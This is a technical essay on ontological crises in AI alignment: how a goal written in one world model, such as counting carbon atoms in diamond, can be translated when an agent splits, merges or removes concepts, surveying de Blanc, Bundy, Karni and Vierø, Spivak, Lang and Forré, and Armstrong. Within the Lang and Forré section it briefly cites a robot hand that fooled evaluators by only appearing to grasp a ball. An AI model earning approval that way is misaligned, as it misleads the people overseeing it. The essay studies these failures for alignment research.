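According to a summary of de Blanc's paper on the Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* page, a fixed ontology severely limits an agent's usefulness, so its designers have to consider adaptability. As a compromise, the agent could build any model but assign value only in terms of its original concepts. But if a new model describes only nuclei and electrons, the agent still has to translate that model into `Atom` and `bonded` before it can evaluate anything.

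A fixed ontology also makes failure harder to notice. Removing Atom can cause an error that alerts someone, but AIXI-atomic's program would run normally and return a count of carbon atoms for every outcome it considered.

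## Revisions that split, merge or remove types

An agent that can revise its schema won't end up like AIXI-atomic, which could explain nuclear physics only by imagining a giant computer made of atoms. But its goal may use a symbol that the new schema has split, merged with another or removed. Splitting a symbol leaves the goal with several possible meanings, while merging can erase a distinction the goal depends on. Removing a symbol leaves a term in the goal undefined.

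### Splitting carbon

Suppose the learner discovers neutrons and replaces the attribute `element` with two new attributes, `protons` and `neutrons`. (If it kept `element` as well, this would be an extension.) The goal asks for atoms of element 6, and there are at least two ways to rewrite that:

```
Broad:   a is carbon if protons(a) = 6
Strict:  a is carbon if protons(a) = 6 and neutrons(a) = 6
```

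Suppose a crystal has 100 atoms that qualify under the old goal. One of them is carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, and its four neighbors are also among the 100. All the other carbon in the crystal is carbon-12. The count is 100 under the broad definition and 95 under the strict one, because excluding the carbon-14 atom also disqualifies its four neighbors, just as its decay into nitrogen would.

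Nothing the learner observed before it knew about neutrons favors either definition. The old schema recorded every isotope of carbon as element 6, so no matter how many of these records the learner collects, it can't use them to find a case where the definitions disagree.

The two definitions lead to different behavior. Under the strict one, replacing the single carbon-14 atom with carbon-12 adds five to the count, so the agent would give up as many as four good sites elsewhere to do it. The strict definition also excludes carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. About 95% of the atoms inside an ordinary diamond would count, because an atom counts only if it and its four neighbors are all carbon-12 (0.989⁵). An agent with the strict goal therefore has a reason to purify its carbon before making anything.

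If a type splits into k subtypes, the old term could mean any of 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of them. For example, if carbon is split into carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14, "carbon" could mean any of seven combinations, four of which include carbon-12.

Combining all the subtypes has the advantage of giving each new state the value that the old goal gave to its old description. A learner that records which old type each new type came from can therefore always recover the old function after a clean split. In this example, recovering it means adopting the broad definition, which stays as close as possible to the original. But the person who wrote the goal might have excluded some isotopes if they had known about them.

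### Why the choice is about values

Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, so the broad reading is correct. Someone who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have added that clause. Arbital argues that anyone who later decides whether the number of neutrons matters is making a decision about values, and compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person.

People are used to caring about whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees share some of those parts with humans. Chimpanzees have a similar brain architecture with a smaller frontal cortex, and they can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they don't have recursive language. Even if we know all these facts and nobody disputes them, we still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will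 contain an answer, whether or not its author noticed. Likewise, an agent can know exactly how carbon-14 differs from carbon-12 without knowing whether to count it.

The choice may be a matter of fact after all, because the author had some purpose in wanting diamonds. A manufacturer of radiation detectors would want diamonds without radioactive carbon, while someone who wanted a hard drill bit might not care. But a schema of atoms and bonds doesn't describe the author's purpose, so the agent would have to learn it some other way, such as by asking.

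Arbital also suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the edge cases. A method might first find a definition that covers at least carbon-12, then identify the doubtful cases for someone to decide. For the crystal above, the formal part would settle 95 of the 100 sites.

### When a term refers to two things

It is tempting to assume that "carbon" always meant one of these definitions, and that nobody knew which. The philosopher Hartry Field rejected this assumption for a term in physics. Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, considered what Newtonian physicists referred to by "mass". Relativity has two quantities that could qualify:

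```
rest mass:          m0
relativistic mass:  m = m0 / √(1 − v²/c²)
```

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. In Newtonian physics, mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. Momentum is also mass times velocity, which in relativity is true only of relativistic mass. At the Earth's orbital speed, 30 kilometers per second, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so the Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them. On Field's view, as summarized in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no fact about which of the two quantities the word "mass" referred to, and we should say that it partially referred to both.

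On Field's account, a sentence containing such a term is true if it is true whichever of the two quantities we substitute, false if it is false both ways, and otherwise neither. "Mass is the same for every observer" is therefore neither true nor false. But "mass is the same for every observer, and momentum is mass times velocity" is false, because each substitution makes one of its two claims false.

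The same ambiguity matters more in a goal. Suppose an agent has to maximize the total mass of the particles in a box, which a Newtonian physicist would have considered a precise goal. If "mass" means rest mass, the agent should add particles. If it means relativistic mass, the agent can instead double the total by accelerating the particles to about 87% of the speed of light.

Applied to the diamond goal, Field's account treats "carbon" as partially referring to what each definition picks out. The agent can then rank some outcomes but not others:

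| Crystal | Broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| A: the crystal with one carbon-14 atom | 100 | 95 |
| B: a pure carbon-12 crystal with 97 sites | 97 | 97 |
| C: a pure carbon-12 crystal with 94 sites | 94 | 94 |

A is better than C under both definitions, so the agent can choose A over C without deciding which definition of carbon is right. A is better than B under one definition and worse under the other. The agent could take a weighted average of the two counts, which favors B if the strict definition has a weight of more than 60%. But someone has to choose the weights, because measuring the crystals can't determine them.

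### Merging carbon and silicon

A learner may merge two types because they behave alike in its data. Carbon (element 6) and silicon (element 14) both form four bonds and can crystallize in the same pattern. A learner that studies only crystal geometry could shorten its programs by replacing both elements with a single type, Tetravalent. A diamond with 100 qualifying sites and a silicon crystal of the same shape would then have the same description. The old goal gives 100 for the diamond and 0 for the silicon crystal, and no function of the new description can return both values.

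If m(s) is the new description of an old state s, the goal U survives a merger under this condition:

```
for all old states s and t,
if m(s) = m(t), then U(s) = U(t)
```

Merging carbon and silicon doesn't meet the condition, but merging helium and neon does, because the goal counts neither helium nor neon and neither bonds to carbon.

The agent might use an average. If three quarters of the crystals in its records were diamond, it could give every crystal of this shape a value of 75. That value is correct on average for the records, but it gives the agent no reason to make diamond instead of silicon, so the agent will make whichever takes fewer resources. If that is silicon, the proportion of diamond falls and 75 becomes too high.

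Recovering from a merger is harder than recovering from a split, because a merger discards information about individual atoms, while after a split the learner only needs to remember which old type each new one came from. The learner can avoid this loss by keeping `element` as a label that its rules copy from each state to the next and otherwise ignore. It could also require the new schema to predict the goal's value as well as the crystal's shape, a test that the merger of carbon and silicon would fail. A learner that only compresses its programs has no such test unless the goal is one of those programs.

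Some mergers correct a mistake. Ancient astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. An agent with the goal of photographing as many planets as possible might have counted them as two, but would count them as one after the merger. The lost distinction was between two names for one planet, so restoring it to keep the old total would be a mistake.

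### Removing a type that has no successor

When the learner replaces Atom with nuclei and electrons, the new schema can define Atom in terms of them. A learner may also remove a type because it concludes that no such things ever existed. Pärnpuu calls a goal about such a type "warrantless", and gives the example of an agent told to find a sister its user doesn't have.

Whether the agent gives up depends on whether it assigns the missing object a tiny probability or none at all. Suppose finding the sister is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything:

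```
expected utility of a = P(sister exists) × P(a finds her | she exists)
```

The first factor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. An agent that is 99.9% sure there is no sister will search as hard as one that is certain she exists. If it then revises its schema so that no possible state contains her, the expected utility of every action becomes 0, and the agent is indifferent between them. An agent with other goals would change its behavior more gradually, because it would weigh the search against those goals and give it less priority as the sister became less likely to exist.

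Removing a type doesn't always make the terms that depended on it useless. Chemists in the 18th century believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and when Joseph Priestley produced oxygen, he named it "dephlogisticated air". The goal of collecting phlogiston has no successor in modern chemistry, but the goal of filling a jar with dephlogisticated air obviously becomes filling it with oxygen, even though the old name refers to a substance that doesn't exist. People can translate the second goal because they know which gas Priestley had in his jar, and an agent would need a comparable way to trace what a term referred to.

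The removed type may also appear only in the reasons for a goal. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor. She can justify the goal in a new way, perhaps by appealing to the common good, because poor people are still in her model of the world. But if her goal had been to obey God, she would have lost a term in the goal itself. An artificial agent's utility function usually contains no reasons, so the agent would keep pursuing its goal even after learning that the designers' reason for it was mistaken, though the designers might have preferred to abandon the goal.

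### Agents that repair their own vocabulary

Symbolic systems have made revisions like these automatically. *Towards a Theory of Diagnosis of Faulty Ontologies* (Bundy, 2011) describes two. ORS (Ontology Repair System) makes plans that rely on services from other agents, such as issuing travel visas, and repairs its ontology when a plan fails. GALILEO repairs physics theories when their predictions conflict with observations.

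Bundy divides an ontology into a signature, which declares the types of its symbols, and a set of axioms. A repair consists of a function that rewrites the signature, a function that rewrites the axioms, or both. In the table below, the first three examples are Bundy's and the others use the Atom schema.

| Repair | System | Example | Question for a goal that uses the old symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
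| Add a precondition | ORS | Getting a visa requires another document | None, but the plan needs another step |
| Add an argument | ORS | A required photograph now has a size | Which sizes count? |
| Split a concept | GALILEO | Matter becomes visible, dark and total matter | Which of the new concepts does the goal mean? |
| Merge concepts | GALILEO | Carbon and silicon become Tetravalent | Does the goal need the distinction? |
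| Add a hidden variable | GALILEO | Decay rate comes to depend on neutrons as well as element | What value should the variable have? |
| Remove a dependence | GALILEO | Bonding no longer depends on neutrons | Did the goal depend on that variable? |

To find the fault, Bundy uses the fact that a plan is also a proof that certain actions will achieve the goal. If the plan fails, the proof's conclusion is false. The rules of logic are sound, so at least one of the statements that directly support the conclusion must be false, and the same is true of the statements that support that one. ORS can ask the service agents which statements are false and trace them back to a false axiom. Deleting the axiom could destroy correct proofs, so Bundy recommends comparing its good and bad uses and adding a condition that excludes the bad ones.

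Sometimes the service agent can't answer because the question isn't in its vocabulary. ORS may expect a service to ask for `Pay(PA, £100)` (PA is the planning agent) and instead receive a question about `Pay(PA, £100, CreditCard)`. This is a clue that `Pay` needs a third argument for the method of payment. Without such a clue, the system can try small changes to the symbol, such as adding an argument or substituting a synonym, and send each version to the service until the service recognizes one. Bundy suggests trying all single changes before any pairs, so that the repaired statement stays close to the original.

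This procedure rewrites a pending sub-goal in the service's vocabulary, and the planner then makes a new plan with the repaired ontology. Bundy gives no separate rule for restating the plan's main goal. Applying the same rewrite to it would often leave a value missing. For example, if the user's goal was to pay £100, the new version has to specify a payment method or allow any method. For a sub-goal, the service can supply the missing value, because ORS treats each service as the final authority on its own conditions. Only the user has that authority over the main goal, and the user might not choose the smallest change to the formula.

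GALILEO has to rely on the physical world, which is less informative. Bundy points out that the world has no ontology of its own, only those that people impose on it. It can supply the results of particular measurements, but not the questions that people want answered. For example, stars in spiral galaxies don't orbit at the speeds that the visible matter predicts, so GALILEO might split "matter" into visible matter, dark matter and total matter. The measurements can support this repair, but they can't show whether an astronomer who asked for a map of the galaxy's matter before anyone had thought of dark matter would want dark matter included.

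### Probabilities when awareness grows

Decision theorists study a similar problem called growing awareness, in which someone comes to consider possibilities they had never thought of. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, distinguishes refinement, which divides an old possibility into several, from expansion, which adds a possibility outside all the old ones. For example, learning that carbon has isotopes is a refinement, while learning that a furnace can produce something other than diamond or graphite is an expansion.

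The best-known theory comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They define a state as a complete assignment of consequences to the available acts. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. A third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. A third act raises it to 2³ = 8 by dividing each original state in two. Karni and Vierø prove, from assumptions about how preferences carry over, that the agent should keep the relative probabilities of the old states:

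```
Expansion:   P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)
Refinement:  P_new(E(s)) / P_new(E(t)) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)
```

Here E(s) is the set of new states that s divides into. Suppose an agent thinks that a furnace will produce diamond with probability 0.6 and graphite with probability 0.4. It then discovers a third possible product and gives it a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. Ordinary Bayesian updating works in the opposite direction, removing possibilities and proportionally raising the probabilities of the rest.

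The theory doesn't determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine prior probabilities either, and that one can infer both from the agent's choices. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) later generalizes the theory so that a discovery can also make some old states impossible, which brings it closer to cases where the learner removes something.

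Critics have found cases where keeping the ratios seems wrong, including one by Anna Mahtani that Pettigrew discusses. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "it's Bob" and "it's a tenant" both have a probability of 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "it's Bob" and "it's a tenant" must stay equally probable, the probability that it's the other tenant has to be zero. This refutes a version of the rule that covers every simple statement. The case doesn't refute a version closer to Karni and Vierø's, which covers only the most specific old possibilities, because "it's a tenant" isn't one of them.

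Pettigrew has a second counterexample for that version. You give a probability of 1/3 to each of three views that your friend Jan might hold: liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. With no other information, you might reasonably give each of the four views a probability of 1/4. You now consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although you considered the two equally likely before.

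This example works only if we have no information about how common the views are. A learner that has measured how often its samples contain carbon has no reason to raise its estimate when it finds that carbon has several isotopes, so keeping the ratios seems right for most of the refinements discussed here. Pettigrew's wider argument doesn't depend on the example. He takes six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and applies them to growing awareness. Some support no constraint, some a modest constraint and some an implausibly strict one, and he concludes that rationality constrains these changes much less than it constrains responses to evidence. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because growing awareness always means drawing finer distinctions.

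### Utilities of new and refined outcomes

These disputes are about probabilities. Karni and Vierø assume that discoveries don't change how the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences, so the new utility function can agree with the old one wherever the old one applied. If diamond was worth 100 and graphite 0, they still are. A value of either 1,000 or −1,000 for the furnace's third product would be consistent with the theory.

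Their theorems also don't cover the carbon-14 case, in which an outcome the agent already valued divides in two. In their model, a new act divides the states but leaves the list of consequences alone. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, allows the agent's awareness of outcomes to become finer as well as more complete. His rule for utilities is that those of unaffected outcomes may change only in this way:

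```
u_new(x) = k · u_old(x) + b,  where k > 0
```

The rule preserves the relative sizes of the differences in value between outcomes that a revision doesn't affect. If graphite, neopentane and diamond were worth 0, 10 and 100, and the revision affected none of them, the gap between diamond and graphite would still be ten times the gap between neopentane and graphite. But if the revision splits "diamond" into diamond with carbon-14 and diamond without it, that outcome is affected, and the rule doesn't set a value for either kind.

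An agent can also prepare for outcomes it can't yet describe. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) includes "none of the above" in the list of consequences, with a utility that represents fear of the unknown or excitement about it. In one example, a sailor can reach India by a familiar route around Africa or try sailing west. Suppose arriving safely is worth 1 and sinking 0, and the familiar route is safe with probability 0.9. The western route has a 0.8 chance of a safe arrival, a 0.05 chance of sinking and a 0.15 chance of something unforeseen. If the unforeseen outcome has utility u, sailing west is better when 0.8 + 0.15u > 0.9, which means u must be greater than 2/3.

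The sailor can use u to choose a route, but u is a value for the unknown in general. If he sails west and finds a continent, "discovering a continent" becomes a consequence with its own utility, which u doesn't determine.

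## Translating a goal by mapping new states to old ones

An agent with a new schema can still use its old goal if it can work out how the old schema would have described each new state. Let φ be a function that takes a new state and returns the corresponding old one. The old utility function U can then evaluate new states:

```
U_new(s) = U(φ(s))
```

Mathematicians write this combined function as U∘φ. After an extension, φ only has to delete whatever the new symbols describe, but finding φ is the hard part after a revision.

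### De Blanc's method

De Blanc computes φ by comparing how the two models behave. He treats each one as a finite-state model, which has a limited number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Chance can affect both the move and the reading, so two kinds of matrix describe the whole model:

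```
T^x = for action x, the probability of moving from each state to each other state
A   = the probability of each sensor reading in each state
```

The subscript 0 marks the old model's matrices, and 1 marks the new model's. φ can be uncertain too, so it is also a matrix. Each column is a new state's probability distribution over the old states, with one row per old state. The value of a new state is the average of U over that distribution.

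De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. An exact matching works in both directions, so he also looks for a matrix that translates old states into new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

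With these two matrices, each model should be able to simulate the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the new state into an old one, applying the old transition rule and translating the result back. The models should also predict the same sensor readings. Reading each product from right to left, the conditions are:

```
T₁^x ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ        A₁ ≈ A₀ φ
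T₀^x ≈ φ T₁^x φ⁻¹        A₀ ≈ A₁ φ⁻¹
```

To measure the errors, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a true distribution p and an approximation q:

```
D(p || q) = sum over outcomes i of p_i · log(p_i / q_i)
```

The divergence is zero if p and q are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The method then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize the total:

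```
sum over actions x of [ D(T₁^x || φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ) + D(T₀^x || φ T₁^x φ⁻¹) ]
  + D(A₁ || A₀ φ) + D(A₀ || A₁ φ⁻¹)
```

The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the last two terms, which must be a mistake. In de Blanc's own example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀φ has three rows, so the product φ⁻¹A₀φ is undefined. The conditions used here, that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀, come from his prose.

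### A corridor with an extra square

In the example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best φ that de Blanc's program found was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
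|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor readings determine how φ maps the ends. If φ matched the new right end to the old one with probability q, the term for A₁ would include −log q, which is zero only when q is 1. The squares in between all produce the same reading, so the method has to match them to old states by how the agent moves among them.

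The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, which gives the four old squares the values (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still goes to the right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer.

Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third square, with values (0, 0, 1, 0). The translated goal is (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent goes to the fourth square. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the second from the right, but in the new one these are different squares. The second from the right gets the higher value because the agent can reach the end from there with one move to the right, as it could from the old third square. If the programmer wanted the agent opposite a door at the third square from the left, the agent will stand in the wrong place, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

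The two models can't simulate each other exactly. In the new corridor, a move to the right from square 3 always leads to square 4. Using φ, the old rule and φ⁻¹, the agent would predict square 4 with a probability of 36%, square 5 with 50% and square 3 with 14%. Some error is unavoidable because a move to the right can end on any of four squares in the new corridor but only three in the old one, and φ⁻¹ can't turn three squares into four different certain predictions.

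De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is reasonably accurate for the old squares, since the two middle ones return to themselves about 85% of the time. It is less accurate for the new squares, such as square 3, which returns to itself only 28% of the time.

These losses build up if an agent keeps translating a goal that it has already translated. After ten translations to the new model and back, the goal of standing on the third square would give the old second and third squares values of about 0.43 and 0.48. An agent that revises its schema repeatedly should therefore keep the original U and its original model, and translate from those each time.

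### Limits of the method

The program searches by hill-climbing: it starts from random matrices and makes small changes until no small change improves them. It stopped at several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. A worse solution could have given the agent a different goal.

The method also assumes that both models have the same actions and sensor readings, so it doesn't apply to an agent that gets a new instrument. De Blanc leaves that case open, along with models whose time steps have different lengths and models with continuous states.

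A larger obstacle is the size of φ, which needs a column for every possible new state. A sample of 100 atoms, each of which could be any of 90 elements, has more than 10¹⁹⁵ possible states, even ignoring bonds. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is intractable for large ontologies.

In practice, he expects that programmers might describe a family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into each before switching the agent on. They could then inspect the results in advance, but only for ontologies in that family.

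### The symmetry problem

Sometimes two mappings fit equally well and give the agent opposite goals. Suppose the old model has two rooms, 1 and 2. The agent's only action is to switch rooms, and its sensor gives the same reading in both. The new model has rooms a and b, which behave the same way. Matching a with 1 and b with 2 makes every divergence zero, and so does matching a with 2 and b with 1. If the goal was to be in room 1, the first mapping sends the agent to room a and the second to room b. The mapping that hill-climbing finds would depend on its random starting point.

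The same thing happens whenever the old model has a symmetry, meaning a rearrangement σ of its states that leaves all its probabilities unchanged. If φ and φ⁻¹ are a best pair, then σφ and φ⁻¹σ⁻¹ are equally good, because σ cancels out:

```
(φ⁻¹σ⁻¹) T₀^x (σφ) = φ⁻¹ (σ⁻¹ T₀^x σ) φ = φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ
A₀ (σφ) = (A₀ σ) φ = A₀ φ
```

The other two terms don't change either. The choice of mapping doesn't matter if U gives each state the same value as its rearranged counterpart, as it would if the goal were to be in either of the two rooms. But if the symmetry moves the goal, structure alone can't determine which mapping is right. The corridor avoids this problem because its two ends give different readings and "left" and "right" are different actions.

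Real cases occur in chemistry, where many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms with the same mass and melting point. If an agent has only a scale and a thermometer, and its model treats the two forms alike, a goal of making the left-handed form could turn into a goal of making the right-handed one. An instrument that measures how a sample rotates polarized light would distinguish the forms, since they rotate it in opposite directions. For the rooms, a record of which room the agent was in when it changed models might be enough. De Blanc's formula takes neither such a record nor the rooms' names as input, although the name "room 1" may be the only evidence of which room the programmer meant.

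### Objections

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, commenters doubted the method. One thought that upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature. The third-square goal supports this view, since neither model contains information about which end of the corridor mattered to the programmer.

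Another commenter liked the idea of looking for near-matches but saw no reason to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D(p || q) generally differs from D(q || p), and the commenter wondered whether an agent that used the divergence would change ontologies erratically. I think the asymmetry is less serious than it looks, because de Blanc's total compares the models in both directions, so swapping the models, and φ with φ⁻¹, leaves it unchanged. But a different measure of error could still produce a different φ, and I see little reason why an agent's goal should depend on that choice.

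Another objection applies to goals that come in degrees. Suppose the agent wants to be as far right as possible, and discovers that each old square consists of ten smaller ones. If φ sends all ten to the same old square, they all have the same value, and the agent will stop as soon as it enters the last group. De Blanc's φ can soften these jumps in value between groups because it returns probabilities. In the five-square corridor, for example, the values (0, 1, 2, 3) become (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3). Alternatively, one could require only that the ten new values average to the old one, and choose the smoothest function that satisfies this, but someone would then have to decide that the goal's author would have wanted smoothness.

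An agent also probably doesn't usually need to deduce φ from scratch. The evidence that persuades someone to adopt a new theory often shows how the new theory relates to the old one. For example, special relativity's rule for combining velocities gives almost the ordinary sum at everyday speeds. Even so, a well-understood theory can leave the meaning of a term in the goal unsettled, as relativity did with "mass".

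### Mapping schemas instead of states

If the models have typed objects, a mapping between the schemas can replace the enormous table of states. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) develops this idea for databases using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. It describes a schema as a set of tables connected by arrows. Each arrow is a column whose entries refer to rows of another table. The schema can also declare that two paths of arrows always lead to the same row. For example, it can require every employee's department to be the same as their manager's department.

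A translation F from schema C to schema D sends each table in C to a table in D, and each column to a path of columns. It has to respect where the columns start and end, as well as the declared equalities. Suppose the old schema C has atoms and bonds, and the new schema D has nuclei and the electron pairs that they share:

```
Atom                            →  Nucleus
element: Atom → Number          →  protons: Nucleus → Number
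Bonded                          →  SharedPair
first, second: Bonded → Atom    →  first, second: SharedPair → Nucleus
```

F runs from the old schema to the new one, but it moves data in the opposite direction. To fill the old Atom table, the computer looks up where F sends Atom and copies the rows of Nucleus. To fill the `element` column, it copies `protons`. It ignores `neutrons`, because F sends nothing there. Spivak calls this operation the pullback and writes it Δ_F. For a new state J, the diamond goal becomes:

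```
U_new(J) = U(Δ_F(J))
```

Δ_F is therefore a φ that works for states with any number of nuclei, and the programmer can write it in a few lines. The programmer can also use it to answer any other question about atoms and bonds from the new data.

Spivak's framework also has two operations that carry data forward from C to D, which an agent might use to keep its old records. In his example, one old table lists three people with their social security numbers, another lists four people with their salaries, and the new schema combines both kinds of information in a single table. Two people appear in both old tables, so there are five people in all. The operation Π joins matching rows and keeps only those two people. The operation Σ keeps all seven rows and fills the missing entries with placeholders. If a goal depends on the number of rows, that number would therefore be 2 or 7, not 5. A rule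 in the new schema can prevent double counting. In an example from *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015), records about amphibians move into a schema for animals that requires each amphibian to count as only one animal.

Moving data to another schema and back is guaranteed to preserve everything only if the two schemas are equivalent, in a precise sense that Spivak defines. Translating a goal doesn't require preserving everything. For example, the pullback loses the number of neutrons, but the diamond goal never used that number.

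Because F must cover every old table and column, some failures become visible. If the learner merges carbon and silicon into Tetravalent and keeps no numerical column for its members, F has nothing to map `element` to. The programmer then learns that no translation exists, whereas a program that searched for Atoms might return 0 without raising an error.

But a translation can satisfy all the rules and still be wrong. The declared equalities rule out translating "manager" as "mentor" if mentors can work in other departments, but nothing in the Atom schema rules out sending `element` to `neutrons`. The goal would then count boron-11, which has five protons and six neutrons, and exclude carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. Sending `element` to `protons` is also a choice, because the goal then counts every isotope of carbon.

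The mathematics does not determine this choice, so whoever builds F must make it. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), an introduction to applied category theory, explains how to specify complex migrations with a mapping between schemas and the operations it induces. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024) describes an algorithm that converts a plan for stacking colored blocks into a plan for a simulated kitchen, without planning again. The algorithm is given a map between the two domains' ontologies, and the correctness of the new plan depends on that map. People understand both of these tasks, which makes the transfer easier than translating a goal into a schema that a learner has just invented.

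### Linear translations that nobody has to write down

In one setting, it can be enough for a translation to exist, even if nobody knows what it is. Lang and Forré (2025) consider how to infer what a person values from their ratings of an AI system's behavior in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The person's ontology describes each possible history by the strengths of various features. The value of a history is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by the feature's reward.

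A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that calculates the old features from the new ones:

```
old_features(h) = Ψ · new_features(h),  for every possible history h
```

Suppose the old feature is the amount of carbon, with a reward of 5 per atom, and the new features are the amounts of carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. Then Ψ = (1 1 1), and each new feature has a reward of 5 per atom. A linear translation may not exist even when the new features determine the old one. For example, the length and width of a rectangular field determine its area, but no weighted sum of them always equals the area, because doubling both would double the sum and quadruple the area.

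People also make mistakes about what they see. Lang and Forré mention an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If we know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can conclude that the evaluator values grasping. Lang and Forré therefore also require Ψ to translate the features that the evaluator believes are present. If it does, the new features can express both the evaluator's real goal and their ratings.

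Recovering the goal also requires a condition that Lang and Forré call completeness. Completeness means that any two sets of rewards that predict the same ratings give the same value to every history. When this holds, any rewards on the new features that reproduce the ratings will give the right goal, so a learner can search for such rewards without needing to find Ψ.

In one of their examples, completeness fails because a person rates four blocks of code without noticing that one has a security vulnerability. The ratings would be the same whatever the person thought of vulnerabilities, so a learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are desirable. Adding one block with a vulnerability that the person does notice solves the problem, even if the person still misses the first one.

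The symmetry problem can also make a model incomplete. Lang and Forré describe a two-by-two grid in which a robot hand has to press a button. The evaluator looks from below and can't tell the top row from the bottom. A reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in every rating, so the ratings can't rule out such a reward. The ambiguity disappears if the learner knows in advance that only pressing can earn a reward and that the evaluator doesn't care about orientation. A similar assumption would make the goal the same in the two rooms.

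These results are mathematical and don't establish that a suitable Ψ exists for any real system. As possible new features, Lang and Forré suggest the internal representations of foundation models. Researchers already use tools called sparse autoencoders to translate such representations linearly into features that people can interpret. Whether those features would include everything an evaluator cares about is an open question. (Research on "natural latents" looks for conditions under which a new model must contain a counterpart of an old concept.)

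### When a goal has several natural translations

All these methods give little guidance on new states that correspond to nothing in the old model. Stuart Armstrong deals with such states in *model splintering formalism*. He represents a model by its features, the environments it covers and its probabilities. A new model refines an old one if its predictions are at least as good as the old model's and there is a function q from some of its environments onto all the old ones. For example, the ideal gas laws treat all gases alike, and a refinement can add features that distinguish one gas from another.

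A refactoring of the old reward function R is a new reward function R* that agrees with it wherever q applies:

```
R*(e) = R(q(e))
```

This is U∘φ again, with q as φ. Environments outside the reach of q can have any value, so the equation usually has many solutions. Armstrong therefore asks for a natural refactoring, one that is simple or natural in some other sense. If there isn't exactly one natural refactoring, the refinement "splinters" the reward function.

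Suppose the diamond goal was written for a model that covered only solid samples, and the new model also covers gases. One natural refactoring counts every qualifying atom, and another counts only those in solids. The two agree on every sample the old model could describe but disagree about neopentane gas, so the reward splinters. Adding features doesn't always have this effect. If we add slow rotation to a model of planets that never collide, a reward that depends only on the planets' positions still has an obvious translation.

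The difficulty is that Armstrong leaves "natural" largely undefined. Without that restriction, nearly every enlargement of the model would splinter the goal, because one can always invent a refactoring with an arbitrary exception for some new case. If "natural" means having a short program, then whether a refactoring is natural depends on which functions are in the learner's library.

A related post, *Reward splintering for AI design*, suggests that when several extensions of its goal seem acceptable, an agent could use a conservative mix of them all. It would check with people at first, and later continue by itself in situations where they can no longer guide it. One conservative rule would be to judge each outcome by the lowest value that any of the extensions gives it. The agent would then get no value from neopentane, because the extension that counts only solids gives it zero. But if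 the extensions also included one that counts only carbon-12, this rule would again give the agent a reason to purify its carbon, whether or not the author cared about isotopes.

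## Conditions under which an old concept must exist in the new model

De Blanc's method searches for the best available translation, and Lang and Forré's results assume that a suitable one exists. Neither shows when an old goal term is certain to have a counterpart in the new model. Logic and probability theory each give a condition that guarantees one. The logical condition is that the new theory and a bridge together leave only one possible meaning for the old term. The probabilistic condition requires no bridge, but the old and new models must agree about some of their observations.

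### When the new description settles the old one

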